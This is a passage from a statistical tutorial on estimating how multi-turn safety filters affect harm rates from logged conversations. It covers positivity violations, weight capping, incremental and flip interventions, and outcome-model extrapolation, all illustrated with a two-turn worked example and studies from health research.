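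Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If the ratio $g_t/p_t$ is at most $C$ at every turn, the weight of a $T$-turn conversation is at most $C^T$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most about

$$V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^{T}}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible outcome, here 1, and the formula leaves out a constant factor. For never filtering in the example above, $C$ is 20. For a rule that differs only slightly from the logging policy, $C$ might be 1.1, and then ten turns multiply the variance by at most about 2.6. Length does most of its damage when the regime of interest is far from what the filter did.

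Jiang and Xie illustrate how much data weighting can waste with a system that has one state and two actions, chosen by coin flip. Each action appears in about half of the logged steps, so a modest log should be enough to learn the effect of each. But to evaluate a rule that always takes one particular action, weighting can use only the sequences with that action at every step, and over 20 steps that is about one sequence in a million. A method that assumes an action's effect depends only on the current state can learn from every step. For a filter, the corresponding assumption would be that a refusal has the same effect whatever came earlier in the conversation, provided the current message is equally risky.

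Without an assumption about outcomes, a better estimator can't do much. For a single decision with propensity $e(X)$, D'Amour and colleagues cite a known lower bound on the variance of any well-behaved estimator of the average effect:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,E\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y(1)\mid X)}{e(X)}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y(0)\mid X)}{1-e(X)}+\big(\tau(X)-\tau\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\tau(X)$ is the effect among cases with features $X$, and $\tau$ is the overall average. The propensities are in the denominators, so the bound grows without limit as they approach 0 or 1. For never filtering in the two-turn example, with a pass chance of 0.001, the equivalent bound is a standard error of 5.4 points, and normalized weighting already achieves 5.5. With more turns, the denominator is a product of propensities, so the bound can grow exponentially with the number of turns too.

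Usable records can run out quickly when a rule makes a series of decisions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested rules for treating sepsis on the records of 3,855 patients. Every four hours, a rule chose one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, which makes 25 possible actions. A patient had a weight above zero, and so counted toward the estimate, only if the doctors' choices matched the rule's at every step. Under the rule that the algorithm learned, an average of only 25 patients met this condition, and only 167 did even under a rule that always took the doctors' most common action.

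Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes. The formula above always gives an equal or smaller number, so the true precision was probably worse.

The patients who remained were also unusual. Those whose treatment matched the learned rule had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay gives fewer chances for treatment to differ from the rule. With one of the normalized estimators, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. That estimate used only patients who had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. The 10% in the two-turn example has the same error, because only conversations with a low-risk second message represent a system without a filter.

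The unnormalized estimators did no better. Some of their estimates were impossible, as the harm rate of 204% was, and fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

Splitting the same stay into more decisions has a similar effect. Sun and Tang divided their records into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. For their more stable group of rules, the effective sample size was 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps and only 26 to 50 with one-hour steps, even though they capped the weights. A developer who logs a filter decision for every sentence instead of every answer could see a similar drop in effective sample size.

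### Why rich text makes overlap harder

The two-turn example describes each message by a single yes-or-no label, but a real message has thousands of features that might matter, and every turn adds more. D'Amour and colleagues also show that positivity holds by a wide margin, given all these features, only under strong conditions.

Suppose that every propensity must lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, and that the filter fires on half of the conversations. The paper proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and passed groups, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart, can then be at most

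$$(1-2\eta)\left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|$$

For $\eta=0.1$ this is about 1.76, however many features there are. When features are independent, their divergences add up, so the sum across all features can be at most about 1.76. With 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each present in about half of conversations, a typical feature could differ in frequency by only about 3 percentage points between the two groups. A filter that works will usually produce much larger differences in the words that matter. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise interprets the result to mean that, with many covariates, the treated and untreated groups have to be nearly balanced on average, which is a strong requirement for data that nobody randomized.

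Correlated features relax the limit, since they partly repeat the same information. D'Amour and colleagues show that when the filter's decision depends on the text only through a summary, overlap in that summary is enough. For example, a filter that acts on a risk score and lets a random 10% of answers through at every score satisfies positivity for conversations of any length and wording.

### Checking the log before trusting the estimate

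Researchers often skip these checks. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported looking for violations.

The simplest check is to count, turn by turn, how many conversations have followed the sequence, separately by risk level. For example, 50,000 conversations pass the first turn, and 30,000 of those continue with a high-risk message. If high-risk messages have a pass chance of 0.001, 30 of these conversations remain after the second turn, along with 18,000 low-risk ones. The total of 18,030 hides the shortage of high-risk conversations. It also helps to count harmful endings, because the estimate depends mostly on 12 of them. For a threshold rule, the analyst can count the surviving copies at each threshold in the same way.

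Next comes the mean raw weight. Conversations that didn't follow the sequence count as zero, and the average over the whole log should be close to 1, because

$$E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{p(a\mid H)}\right]=1$$

whenever positivity holds. With a structural gap in the two-turn example, it is 0.4. The missing 0.6 is the support divergence, so this check also estimates how much of the population the log can't represent. The analyst has to calculate it before normalizing, which forces the average to 1, and separately for each sequence. If the filter catches every high-risk second message whatever happened at the first turn, the average of the stabilized weights over all four sequences is 0.80, which looks less alarming.

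The mean weight normally varies somewhat around 1. At a pass chance of 0.001, its standard error is 0.11, so a mean of 0.85 could easily arise by chance but 0.4 could not.

A mean of 1 doesn't rule out a gap, though. In the earlier example of a filter with a threshold of 0.8, weights based only on the high-risk label averaged 1, but the estimate was still about 11 points too low. The check can only find gaps in variables that the propensities depend on.

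Each conversation with a very large weight is worth reading individually. With a pass chance of 0.001, 30 of the 18,030 unfiltered conversations account for 60% of the total weight. Reading 30 transcripts takes little time, and some may be logging errors or overrides rather than genuine passes. Spreafico treats stabilized weights of 20 or more, along with a spread that widens over time, as signs of a positivity problem. The stabilized weights in this example reach about 360.

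A decision tree can find gaps that depend on several features at once, such as high-scoring messages from accounts with an earlier refusal. At each turn, the analyst fits a tree to predict the filter's action, using only the conversations that have followed the sequence so far. The tree divides these conversations into groups, and the analyst lists the groups in which the action of interest almost never occurred. The tree's inputs must include the filter's actual inputs, including the raw score. The groups must also be reasonably large, because finding no passes among 30 conversations is compatible with a pass chance of nearly 10%. For any group with no passes, it is worth checking the filter's rule to see whether the gap is structural.

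The last check is a parametric bootstrap. *Diagnosing Bias in the Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighted Estimator*, by Wang, Petersen and colleagues, turned this method into a diagnostic tool for analyses of HIV treatment. The analyst fits models of how users behave, how the filter acts and which conversations end in harm, then uses them to generate many artificial logs in which the true harm rate is known. The analyst applies the weighting to each log and estimates the bias by comparing the average result with the true rate. In the two-turn example with a pass chance of 0.0001, the normalized estimate would average about 26% instead of 28%, so a near-violation causes some bias as well as noise. Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, examined the diagnostic in simulations, some with propensities as low as 0.001.

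With a structural gap, the analyst has to guess a harm rate for the conversations missing from the log before running the bootstrap. If the guess is 40%, normalized weighting gives 10% on the artificial logs when the simulated true rate is 28%. But if the model extends the 10% rate from low-risk messages to high-risk ones, the simulated true rate is also 10%, and the bootstrap shows no bias. The bootstrap is better at measuring the damage from a near-violation than at discovering a gap, which is a good reason to run it last.

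### What it costs to cap the weights

Many analysts cap (or truncate) extreme weights, as in the health-coaching and phishing studies. Capping reduces the variance by making rare conversations count for less, but if those conversations differ from the others, it also shifts the estimate toward the others.

With a pass probability of 0.001, capping weights at 100 cuts the weight of each of the 30 high-risk conversations from 2,000 to 100, so together they represent 3,000 conversations instead of 60,000. The estimated harm rate falls from 28% to 5% with raw weights, or to 12% with normalized weights. The standard error of the normalized estimate also falls, from 5.5 points to about 0.75, which produces a narrow confidence interval far from the true rate.

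Capping weights at a percentile can distort the estimate even more. The 30 conversations are less than 0.2% of the unfiltered ones, so the 99th percentile of the weights in that group is 2.22, the weight of a low-risk conversation. A cap at that percentile removes the whole correction and gives an estimate of 10%, the same as if no high-risk message had ever passed. This error would be easy to miss because the cap changes fewer than 1% of the weights.

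Reporting the estimate under several caps shows the problem. The normalized estimate here is 28% with no cap, 23% with a cap of 1,000 and 12% with a cap of 100. An estimate that changes this much depends mainly on the conversations that the cap affects. A stable estimate is less informative, because a structural gap leaves no large weights to cap and the estimate stays at 10% with or without a cap.

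Spreafico tested capping in simulations of HIV treatment with up to 40 time points. The setup resembles a safety filter because patients in poor health rarely went untreated. In one scenario, each simulated study had 500 patients. Only about 10% of them had any chance of remaining untreated when their CD4 count was below 400. The table shows results for the coefficient most directly related to starting treatment, averaged over 1,000 simulated studies. The root mean squared error combines bias and variability.

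| Cap on the weights | Average estimate (truth −1.5) | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 0.47 | 1.32 |

The mild cap reduced the total error for this coefficient by about a third. The stricter cap made the estimates look the most precise but removed most of the effect. A coefficient of −1.5 means starting treatment immediately cuts the odds of death by 78%, while −0.27 means a cut of only 24%.

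In the most severe scenarios, patients who were never treated appeared to survive longer than those who were always treated, the reverse of the truth. Stricter caps made this error worse. With 1,000 patients and no cap, the estimated survival curves came close to the true ones once about 80% of patients had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated when in poor health. With the mild cap, 50% was enough.

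Some of the bias remained in larger samples, which rarity alone doesn't explain. In the simulated data, the chance of treatment jumps when the CD4 count falls below the threshold, but the fitted model is a logistic curve with no jump. The propensities near the threshold are therefore probably wrong, although Spreafico considers the treatment model correctly specified. That error wouldn't shrink with more patients. An analyst who fits a smooth curve to the actions of a threshold filter would make the same mistake.

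## Changing the question to one the logs can answer

When a log can't show what would happen without the filter, an analyst can ask about a smaller change instead. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe this as trading some closeness to the original question for an effect that the data can identify. Restricting the sample and modifying the intervention both make this trade. Capping the weights also moves the estimate away from the original question, but it leaves the new question undefined.

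For a new filter that takes action $a$ with probability $g_t(a\mid h)$, so that each turn contributes the familiar factor of $g_t/p_t$ to the weight, positivity requires only that

$$g_t(a\mid h)>0\;\Rightarrow\;p_t(a\mid h)>0$$

for every history that could arise under the new filter. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* points out that this can hold even when the more familiar condition, that both actions are possible after every history, fails. Removing the filter means passing every answer, including those that the old filter almost never passed. Most of the alternatives below keep $g_t$ close to $p_t$ where examples are scarce.

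The numbers in this section come from the two-turn example, with high-risk second messages passing the filter with probability 0.001. The harm rate in the log is 9.7%. Removing the filter would raise it to 28%, but an estimate of that rate from 100,000 logged conversations has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

### Keeping only the supported cases

Trimming drops the histories in which either action was too rare. For a single decision, the trimmed effect is

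$$E\big[Y(1)-Y(0)\;\big|\;\varepsilon\le p(1\mid H)\le 1-\varepsilon\big]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small cut-off such as 0.01. If a filter acts at random for scores between 0.6 and 0.9 and always does the same thing outside that range, the trimmed effect covers only the conversations with scores in the range.

*Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) describes two drawbacks of using propensities to choose the group. If analysts use estimated propensities, the effect is defined only for the sample at hand, because the group depends on those estimates. Using the true propensities avoids this, but the sharp cut-off then makes the effect hard to estimate with flexible models. Neither problem arises if the developer recorded the exact propensities.

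Bonvini and colleagues also show how to turn trimming into a rule that a developer could apply to every conversation. The rule sets the action to $a$ where both actions have support, always filters where filtering was nearly certain, and never filters where it was nearly impossible. Comparing the rule for $a=1$ with the rule for $a=0$ gives the effect in the supported group multiplied by that group's share of conversations.

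Trimming is harder when decisions are repeated. In the two-turn example, every conversation has a first-turn propensity of 0.5, so trimming on first-turn features drops no conversations. The gap occurs at the second turn, where it affects 60% of the conversations whose first answer passed.

Dropping conversations with high-risk second messages doesn't solve this, because the first filter affects which conversations have them. Like adjusting for the second message, it would hide the first filter's benefit and compare different kinds of users. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (McClean and Díaz, 2025) explains that weighting on features from before the first decision can't fix later gaps, while conditioning on later features can introduce collider bias.

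### Moving the threshold a little

A modified treatment policy takes the action that would have happened anyway and changes it by a fixed rule. In an example from *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2020), anyone who would have exercised for less than 30 minutes a day exercises for 30 minutes, and everyone else does what they would have done. With repeated decisions, the rule applies at each turn to the "natural" action, which is the one that would occur if the policy made all its earlier changes and then stopped just before that turn.

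Suppose a developer had varied a filter's threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.9 from turn to turn. The analyst could then treat the threshold $c_t$ itself as the action, and study a policy that raises it by 0.05 wherever possible:

$$d(c_t,h_t)=\begin{cases}c_t+0.05 & \text{if } c_t\le u_t(h_t)-0.05\\ c_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $u_t(h_t)$ is the highest threshold that the logging policy could use after history $h_t$. The second line keeps the policy within the range of the log. Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues (2024), in *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*, illustrate the same point with lung surgery. Shortening every operation by 15 minutes would produce durations below any in the data, but shortening only those that last over an hour can avoid this. The approach would also suit steering if its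 strength were adjustable and a developer were considering reducing it by, say, 10%.

Positivity here means that if action $a$ can occur after history $h$, then so can $d(a,h)$. For a filter with one threshold, the action is whether the filter fires. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lets answers with scores in that band pass and changes no other decision. The weight is therefore 1 outside the band, and the band is the only place where the log must include answers that passed.

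For example, suppose that one in ten high-risk second messages scores between 0.80 and 0.85, that the filter randomly passes 20% of the messages in this band, and that they have the same harm rates as other high-risk messages. A log of 100,000 conversations then has 900 passes in the band, each with a weight of 5. Passing the whole band at the second turn would raise the harm rate by about 1.1 points. The analyst can estimate this even if the log contains no passes above 0.85.

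But if the old filter fired on everything above 0.80, the log contains no passes above that score, and raising the threshold by even 0.05 leaves a structural gap. The effect of a small change is easier to estimate only if the log has some variation in the action taken in the cases the change would affect.

Policies that depend on the natural action also require a stronger form of sequential exchangeability. The log has to record everything that affects both an action and any later action, message or outcome. An unlogged strict mode that made the filter fire more often at both turns would violate this condition, even if it were unrelated to harm. Díaz and colleagues note that the usual form is enough if the new action is drawn at random from the altered distribution instead of being produced by altering the natural action.

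### Multiplying the odds of filtering

Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes multiplying the odds of an action by a factor $\delta$ at every turn. If $\pi_t$ is the propensity for filtering, the new probability is

$$g_t(1\mid h)=\frac{\delta\,\pi_t(h)}{\delta\,\pi_t(h)+1-\pi_t(h)}$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a probability of 50% becomes 60%, and 5% becomes 7.3%. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 stay where they are, so the method needs no positivity condition, only consistency and sequential exchangeability. Each turn contributes a factor of

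$$\frac{g_t}{p_t}=\begin{cases}\delta/D_t & \text{if the filter fired}\\ 1/D_t & \text{if the answer passed}\end{cases}$$

to the conversation's weight, where $D_t=1-(1-\delta)\,\pi_t(H_t)$.

If a developer wants to filter less, $\delta$ is below 1, and each turn multiplies the weight by at most $1/\delta$. Halving the odds of filtering therefore keeps each turn's factor below 2, even if a pass was very unlikely, but the factors from ten turns could still multiply to about 1,000.

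In the two-turn example, halving the odds of filtering lowers its probability from 50% to 33% at the first turn, but only from 99.9% to 99.8% for high-risk second messages. The harm rate rises from 9.7% to 9.9%. Cutting the odds to a hundredth still leaves 91% of high-risk second messages filtered and raises the harm rate only to 11.6%. The harm rate approaches 28% as $\delta$ approaches zero, but the weights also grow.

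Odds shifts are most useful for long conversations. Kennedy calculates that even a simple randomized trial with ten yes-or-no decisions would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing any of the 1,024 possible sequences. With an odds shift, the analyst instead estimates one curve showing how the average outcome changes with $\delta$. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (2019) emphasizes that this holds for any number of decisions. Kennedy used the method to study how marriage rates would change if young people's yearly odds of going to prison were higher or lower. Bonvini and colleagues report that this analysis covered 4,781 people over ten years, with $\delta$ from 0.2 to 5.

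If a filter is deterministic, every propensity is 0 or 1, so no value of $\delta$ changes anything and the curve is a flat line at the logged harm rate. Bonvini and colleagues test for an effect by checking whether a flat line fits within the curve's confidence band. This test would never detect an effect for a filter with a fixed threshold, however much harm the filter prevented. The analyst should therefore check how much each $\delta$ changes the amount of filtering before interpreting a flat curve.

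Kennedy acknowledges that odds shifts are more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes vary as an intervention becomes more or less common, but they are less useful for deciding which messages to filter.

### Changing one turn

A developer may only want to know whether filtering at a particular turn helps, given how the system behaves at the other turns. The average outcome if action $a$ always occurs at turn $t$, with the logging policy in charge everywhere else, is

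$$E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t=a\}\,Y}{p_t(a\mid H_t)}\right]$$

The formula contains one propensity instead of a product. If each answer in a risky conversation has a 5% chance of passing, the largest weight is 20, compared with 8,000 for a three-turn sequence with no filtering. Positivity and exchangeability need to hold only at turn $t$. The analyst can also limit the comparison to conversations that reached turn $t$, or trim those with poor support at that turn, because both criteria depend only on what happened before the action. In the example, trimming the second-turn decision leaves the low-risk messages, for which filtering lowers the harm rate from 10% to 5%.

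An odds shift can also be limited to a single turn $t$. Bonvini and colleagues point out that $\delta$ can differ between turns, so setting it to 1 at every other turn changes the odds only at turn $t$.

The outcome should still be harm at the end of the conversation, not the rating of the next answer, which the health-coaching study used. Even with that outcome, the effect of filtering the first turn depends on how later turns are filtered. In the example, filtering the first turn lowers the harm rate by 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.19, because the second filter catches almost every high-risk message that the first would have prevented. If nothing filtered the second turn, the first filter would lower the harm rate by 9 points.

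### Flipping toward a target sequence

Odds shifts change every uncertain decision a little. McClean, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions*, instead target a particular sequence, such as never filtering, and leave decisions unchanged only where the data provide too little support for changing them.

At each turn, the filter first makes its usual decision. If that decision matches the target, it stands. If not, the system switches it to the target with probability $f_t(h)$, which the analyst chooses so that it falls to zero where the target action has no support. The filter then makes its next decision on whatever the user writes in response. The probability of taking the target action $a_t$ becomes

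$$g_t(a_t\mid h)=p_t(a_t\mid h)+f_t(h)\,\{1-p_t(a_t\mid h)\}$$

and the weight is again the product of $g_t/p_t$. Setting $f_t=1$ everywhere gives the original sequence and requires positivity in full. The simplest alternative is a cut-off, with $f_t=1$ if the target action had a propensity of at least 0.01 and $f_t=0$ otherwise.

Suppose the target is no filtering and the cut-off is 0.01. At the first turn, passing had a propensity of 0.5, so every answer passes, and 60% of users go on to send a high-risk message. Passing a low-risk second message had a propensity of 0.9, so all of those answers pass too. Passing a high-risk one had a propensity of only 0.001, so the filter carries on as before and blocks nearly all of them. The harm rate is

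$$0.6\,(0.001\times0.4+0.999\times0.1)+0.4\times0.1\approx0.100$$

compared with 0.28 for removing the filter. The filter stays on for exactly the messages where it prevents the most harm. The largest weight is 2.22 instead of 2,000, and the standard error is 0.14 points instead of 5.5.

McClean and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, if we compare flipping toward the intervention with flipping away from it and divide by the difference in how many people receive it, we get the average effect weighted by $f$. Trimming is the special case where $f$ is 1 for supported cases and 0 for the rest. Many familiar weighted averages can therefore be interpreted as comparisons between policies that someone could carry out.

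For repeated decisions, the standardized effect is the difference in harm rates divided by the average difference in treatment per turn. In the example, flipping toward always filtering gives a harm rate of 6.5%, because filtering has enough support everywhere. That is 3.5 points lower than flipping toward no filter, with 0.70 more filtered answers per turn, so the standardized effect is 5.0 points. The same calculation comparing always filtering with never filtering gives 21.5 points.

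A sharp cut-off can make the answer unstable. If the chance of passing a high-risk message were 0.009, the flip would give a harm rate of 10.2%, but at 0.011 it would give 28%. When the analyst must estimate the propensities, a small error could change which of these rates the analysis estimates. McClean and colleagues therefore prefer a smooth function, such as $f=1-e^{-20p}$, where $p$ is the propensity of the target action. Each turn can then multiply the weight by at most 21. With a pass chance of 0.001, this function flips about 2% of the filtered high-risk messages and gives a harm rate of 10.4%.

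Some critics of policies like this object that nobody knows what treatment a patient would have received without the policy. A filter mostly avoids this problem because its developer can let it reach a decision and then override it. Flips that depend on the natural action need the stronger form of exchangeability, but McClean and colleagues give a version that needs only the usual form.

The larger difficulty is interpretation, because a flip at one turn changes which flips happen later. In a variation of the example, high-risk and low-risk second messages lead to harm 20% of the time if they pass, but filtering a high-risk one reduces this to 10%. If nothing filters the second turn, the first filter makes no difference to harm. Yet flipping toward (1,0) gives a harm rate of about 17%, and flipping toward (0,0) gives about 14%. The first filter seems harmful because it leads to fewer high-risk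 second messages, the only ones still filtered at that turn. Both figures are correct for their policies, but the difference between them isn't the effect of the first filter alone.

### Weighting by both possible histories

McClean and Díaz propose a different effect to avoid this mixing. They compare the same person's outcomes under two fixed sequences, $\bar a$ and $\bar a'$, and give each person a weight that depends on the support for both:

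$$\psi=E\Big[\{Y(\bar a)-Y(\bar a')\}\prod_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,w_t'\Big]$$

The weight $w_t$ depends on how likely the logging policy was to take the action in $\bar a$, given the messages the user would have sent under $\bar a$. The weight $w_t'$ is defined the same way for $\bar a'$. If the user's outcome is the same under both sequences, the user contributes zero, whatever the weights.

In the earlier version of the example with three kinds of user, a cut-off of 0.01 removes everyone who would send a high-risk message after a passed answer. The 40% who never send one remain, and always filtering lowers their harm rate from 10% to 5%. Since the formula doesn't divide by the total weight, $\psi$ is 40% of that 5-point reduction, or a reduction of 2 points.

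No developer could run a policy that produces this effect. Each weight depends on what the same user would write after a filtered answer and after a passed one, and no experiment can show both. McClean and Díaz accept this limitation to isolate the contrast between the two sequences. A developer could carry out flip interventions, but their effects include changes in later filtering, so they don't isolate that contrast.

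McClean and Díaz derive a formula for the effect under the stronger form of exchangeability, but the formula applies both weights to the one message in the log, which seems to need a further assumption. Suppose every conversation ended in harm regardless of the filter. The true effect would be zero, but in the example the formula would give 30 points because it keeps only the low-risk second messages. These make up 70% of second messages after a filtered answer and 40% after a passed one.

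The formula can also give zero when the true effect is large. McClean and Díaz show that this happens if the histories after the two sequences have no values in common, which is possible even when every action is random and positivity holds. Sticky routing could cause this lack of overlap in a filter's log. If the history includes which model is currently answering, and a filtered first answer always moves the conversation to the fallback model, then no second-turn history can follow both first actions. McClean and Díaz advise checking how much the histories overlap before interpreting the result.

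The choice between the two effects can matter in practice. Both papers use the same smooth weights and the same data on 545 workers over four years to estimate how union membership affected wages. On the log-wage scale, the standardized flip effect is 0.064 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.107), and the cross-world effect is 0.216 (0.046 to 0.387). The intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of the gap. Unrecorded differences between union members and other workers could also bias both estimates.

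### Whether anyone asked the new question

Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that changing which effect is estimated can make a study less useful for policy, because the new estimate may not represent the population that policymakers care about. Rudolph (2022) lists changing the target as one of three responses to missing support, along with reporting the imprecision openly and smoothing over the gap with a parametric model.

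The objection has real force for filters, as the options in the two-turn example show.

| Change to the filter | Harm rate | Standard error, in points | Second answers still filtered | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 0.09 | 50% | 1 |
| Odds of filtering halved | 9.9% | 0.10 | 53% | 2.7 |
| Odds of filtering cut to a hundredth | 11.6% | 0.57 | 54% | 180 |
| Flip toward no filter, cut-off of 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.14 | 60% | 2.2 |
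| Flip toward no filter, smooth | 10.4% | 0.19 | 59% | 42 |
| Filter removed | 28.0% | 5.5 | 0% | 2,000 |

The precise estimates are all close to the current harm rate. In each case the second filter fires more often than before, because passing more first answers leads to more high-risk messages. Someone who took the 10.0% as evidence that the filter does little would underestimate by 18 points the harm from removing it.

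But developers rarely plan to remove a filter. Anthropic, for example, said it hoped to narrow its filter for biology and chemistry, which means deciding which flagged requests to let through. Kennedy similarly argues that real changes are often gradual, as when doctors prescribe a little less or judges become slightly more lenient. A developer choosing between thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85 has little need to know the harm rate with no filter.

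This reply works best for modified treatment policies, which can describe the planned change exactly. It is weaker for odds shifts, which slightly change all the uncertain decisions, whereas raising a threshold changes every decision in a narrow band of scores and none outside it. A reassuring curve over $\delta$ therefore doesn't show that a new threshold is safe. Flips are useful when a developer would be willing to switch the filter off wherever the log has enough passes and leave it on elsewhere. The analyst should then report both the harm rate and how often the filter stays on (60% of second answers in the example).

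## Filling the gap with outcome models or reporting bounds

Sometimes the developer is deciding whether to remove the filter, so estimating the effect of a smaller change isn't enough. If the log has no unfiltered examples of the cases that matter, the analyst has to assume something about them. In the two-turn example, suppose the second filter catches every high-risk message. The log still shows that 60% of users send a high-risk second message after their first answer passes, but not how often harm would follow if the second answer passed too. The true rate is 40%, but the analyst can't learn this from the log and has to either predict the rate or report bounds on it.

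### Predicting the missing outcomes

In outcome regression, the analyst models how harm depends on the history and the filter's actions, then uses the model to predict harm under a different sequence. The parametric g-formula extends this to several turns. The analyst fits one model for the user's next message and another for harm, simulates many conversations in which the filter follows the regime of interest, and averages the simulated harm.

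Modeling everything a user might write is hard, so many analysts work backward instead. They first predict harm from the history before the last decision, assuming that the filter takes the regime's action there. They then predict that prediction from the history one turn earlier, and so on back to the start:

$$Q_{T+1}=Y,\qquad Q_t(H_t)=E\big[Q_{t+1}(H_{t+1})\mid H_t,\,A_t=a_t\big]$$

In the original example, this gives the same 28% for never filtering as the g-formula.

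Outcome models can use rare examples more efficiently than weighting does. If high-risk messages pass with probability 0.001, the log has 30 passes after an unfiltered first turn and 15 after a filtered one. Weighting uses only the 30 to estimate harm without a filter. If we assume the first filter affects harm only through the second message, an outcome model can use all 45, which cuts the standard error from 5.5 to 4.4 points.

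When no high-risk message passes, the model has to extrapolate. The table shows three models that differ in how they combine the effects of risk and filtering. Each has three coefficients and fits the three harm rates in the log exactly.

| Assumption | Predicted harm when a high-risk message passes | Estimated harm rate with no filter | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences add up | 15% | 13.0% | 0.2 |
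| Odds ratios multiply (logistic regression) | 19% | 15.4% | 0.6 |
| Rates multiply | 20% | 16.0% | 0.8 |
| Truth | 40% | 28.0% | |

All three are far too low. Filtering divides harm by four after high-risk messages but only by two after low-risk ones, and the models assume that the effect estimated from low-risk messages also holds for high-risk ones. An interaction term would fix this, but estimating it requires some high-risk passes. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, point out that the g-formula is undefined in a structural gap because it requires the average outcome of cases that never occur. Software still returns a number because a fitted regression gives a prediction for any input.

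### Why double robustness doesn't help

Augmented IPW starts from the outcome model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat Q_1(H_{i1})+\sum_{t=1}^{T}W_{it}\big\{\hat Q_{t+1}(H_{i,t+1})-\hat Q_t(H_{it})\big\}\Big]$$

Here $\hat Q_{T+1}$ is the recorded outcome, and $W_{it}$ is the usual weight up to turn $t$, which becomes zero once a conversation leaves the sequence.

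Suppose the pass chance is 0.001 and the analyst uses the first model in the table, which predicts 15% harm when a high-risk message passes. The starting estimate is 13%. Of the 30 high-risk passes, 40% end in harm, so the model's predictions for them are 25 points too low on average. Each pass has a weight of 2,000, so correcting for these errors adds 15 points and brings the estimate to 28%.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right at each turn. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, gives the exact bias for fixed fitted models:

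$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\Big[\hat W_{t-1}\,\frac{\hat p_t-p_t}{\hat p_t}\,\big(\hat Q_t-Q_t\big)\Big]$$

where $p_t$ is the propensity of the regime's action. Each term multiplies an error in the propensity by an error in the outcome model, so a developer who knows the propensities exactly can afford a poor outcome model.

That protection disappears in a structural gap. The true propensity there is zero, so the fraction equals 1 for any positive fitted propensity, and the outcome model's full error enters the estimate. In the example, the bias is $0.6\times(0.15-0.40)=-0.15$. Knowing the filter's exact rule doesn't help, because with no high-risk passes there are no prediction errors to weight, and the estimate stays at 13%.

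In Cao's simulations of patients taking an obesity drug, the estimates from four models had a spread of 0.66 percentage points of weight loss among patients with support in the data, and the correction cut that to 0.03. The correction isn't available for patients without support, and for them an extrapolation that ignored the physiology of weight change was off by 0.5 percentage points.

Longitudinal targeted estimation corrects the predictions themselves. Starting at the last turn, the analyst adjusts the predictions until their weighted errors average zero, then uses the adjusted predictions as the outcome for the turn before. The final estimate is an average of predicted probabilities, so it always stays between 0% and 100%. Augmented IPW can give estimates outside that range, such as 183% when the pass chance is 0.00001 and the only high-risk pass ends in harm. In a gap, neither method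 has errors to use for the correction.

Information about a gap has to come from outside the logs. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) combines a statistical model where data exist with a mathematical model, built from external information, where they don't. For a filter, that information might come from testing the chat model on similar requests or from simulation with the actual model. The estimate for the gap is only as reliable as that information.

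### Extrapolating along a curve

An MSM over thresholds uses its assumed shape to estimate harm at thresholds missing from the log. Suppose the earlier curve, $0.07+0.02c+0.16c^2$, came from a log in which the developer varied the threshold at random between 0.3 and 0.8. It would still give a harm rate of 25% with no filter ($c=1$), although no answer scoring above 0.8 ever passed.

Adding $k(c-0.8)^2$ to the curve only above a threshold of 0.8 changes nothing at any threshold the developer used, so the log can't rule it out. With $k=0.75$ the harm rate without a filter is 28%, and with $k=3.75$ it is 40%. The standard error doesn't reflect this, because it measures how much the coefficients would vary from log to log if the quadratic were correct. It grows outside the range of the data, but a log four times as large would halve it without removing the error from a wrong shape.

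MSMs over sequences extrapolate too. *Living forwards or understanding backwards?* (Liang, Türkmen and colleagues, 2026), a study of statin adherence, notes that a simpler MSM can rely on variation across the whole follow-up period instead of requiring positivity at every time point. This is useful if the effect is similar over time, but in the two-turn example it isn't. With no high-risk passes, the log can still be used to estimate the harm rates for filtering only the second turn (8%) and both turns (6.5%). An MSM in which every filtered turn lowers harm by the same amount fits both rates and puts the rate without a filter at 9.5%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points.

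### Replacing the long product with a state

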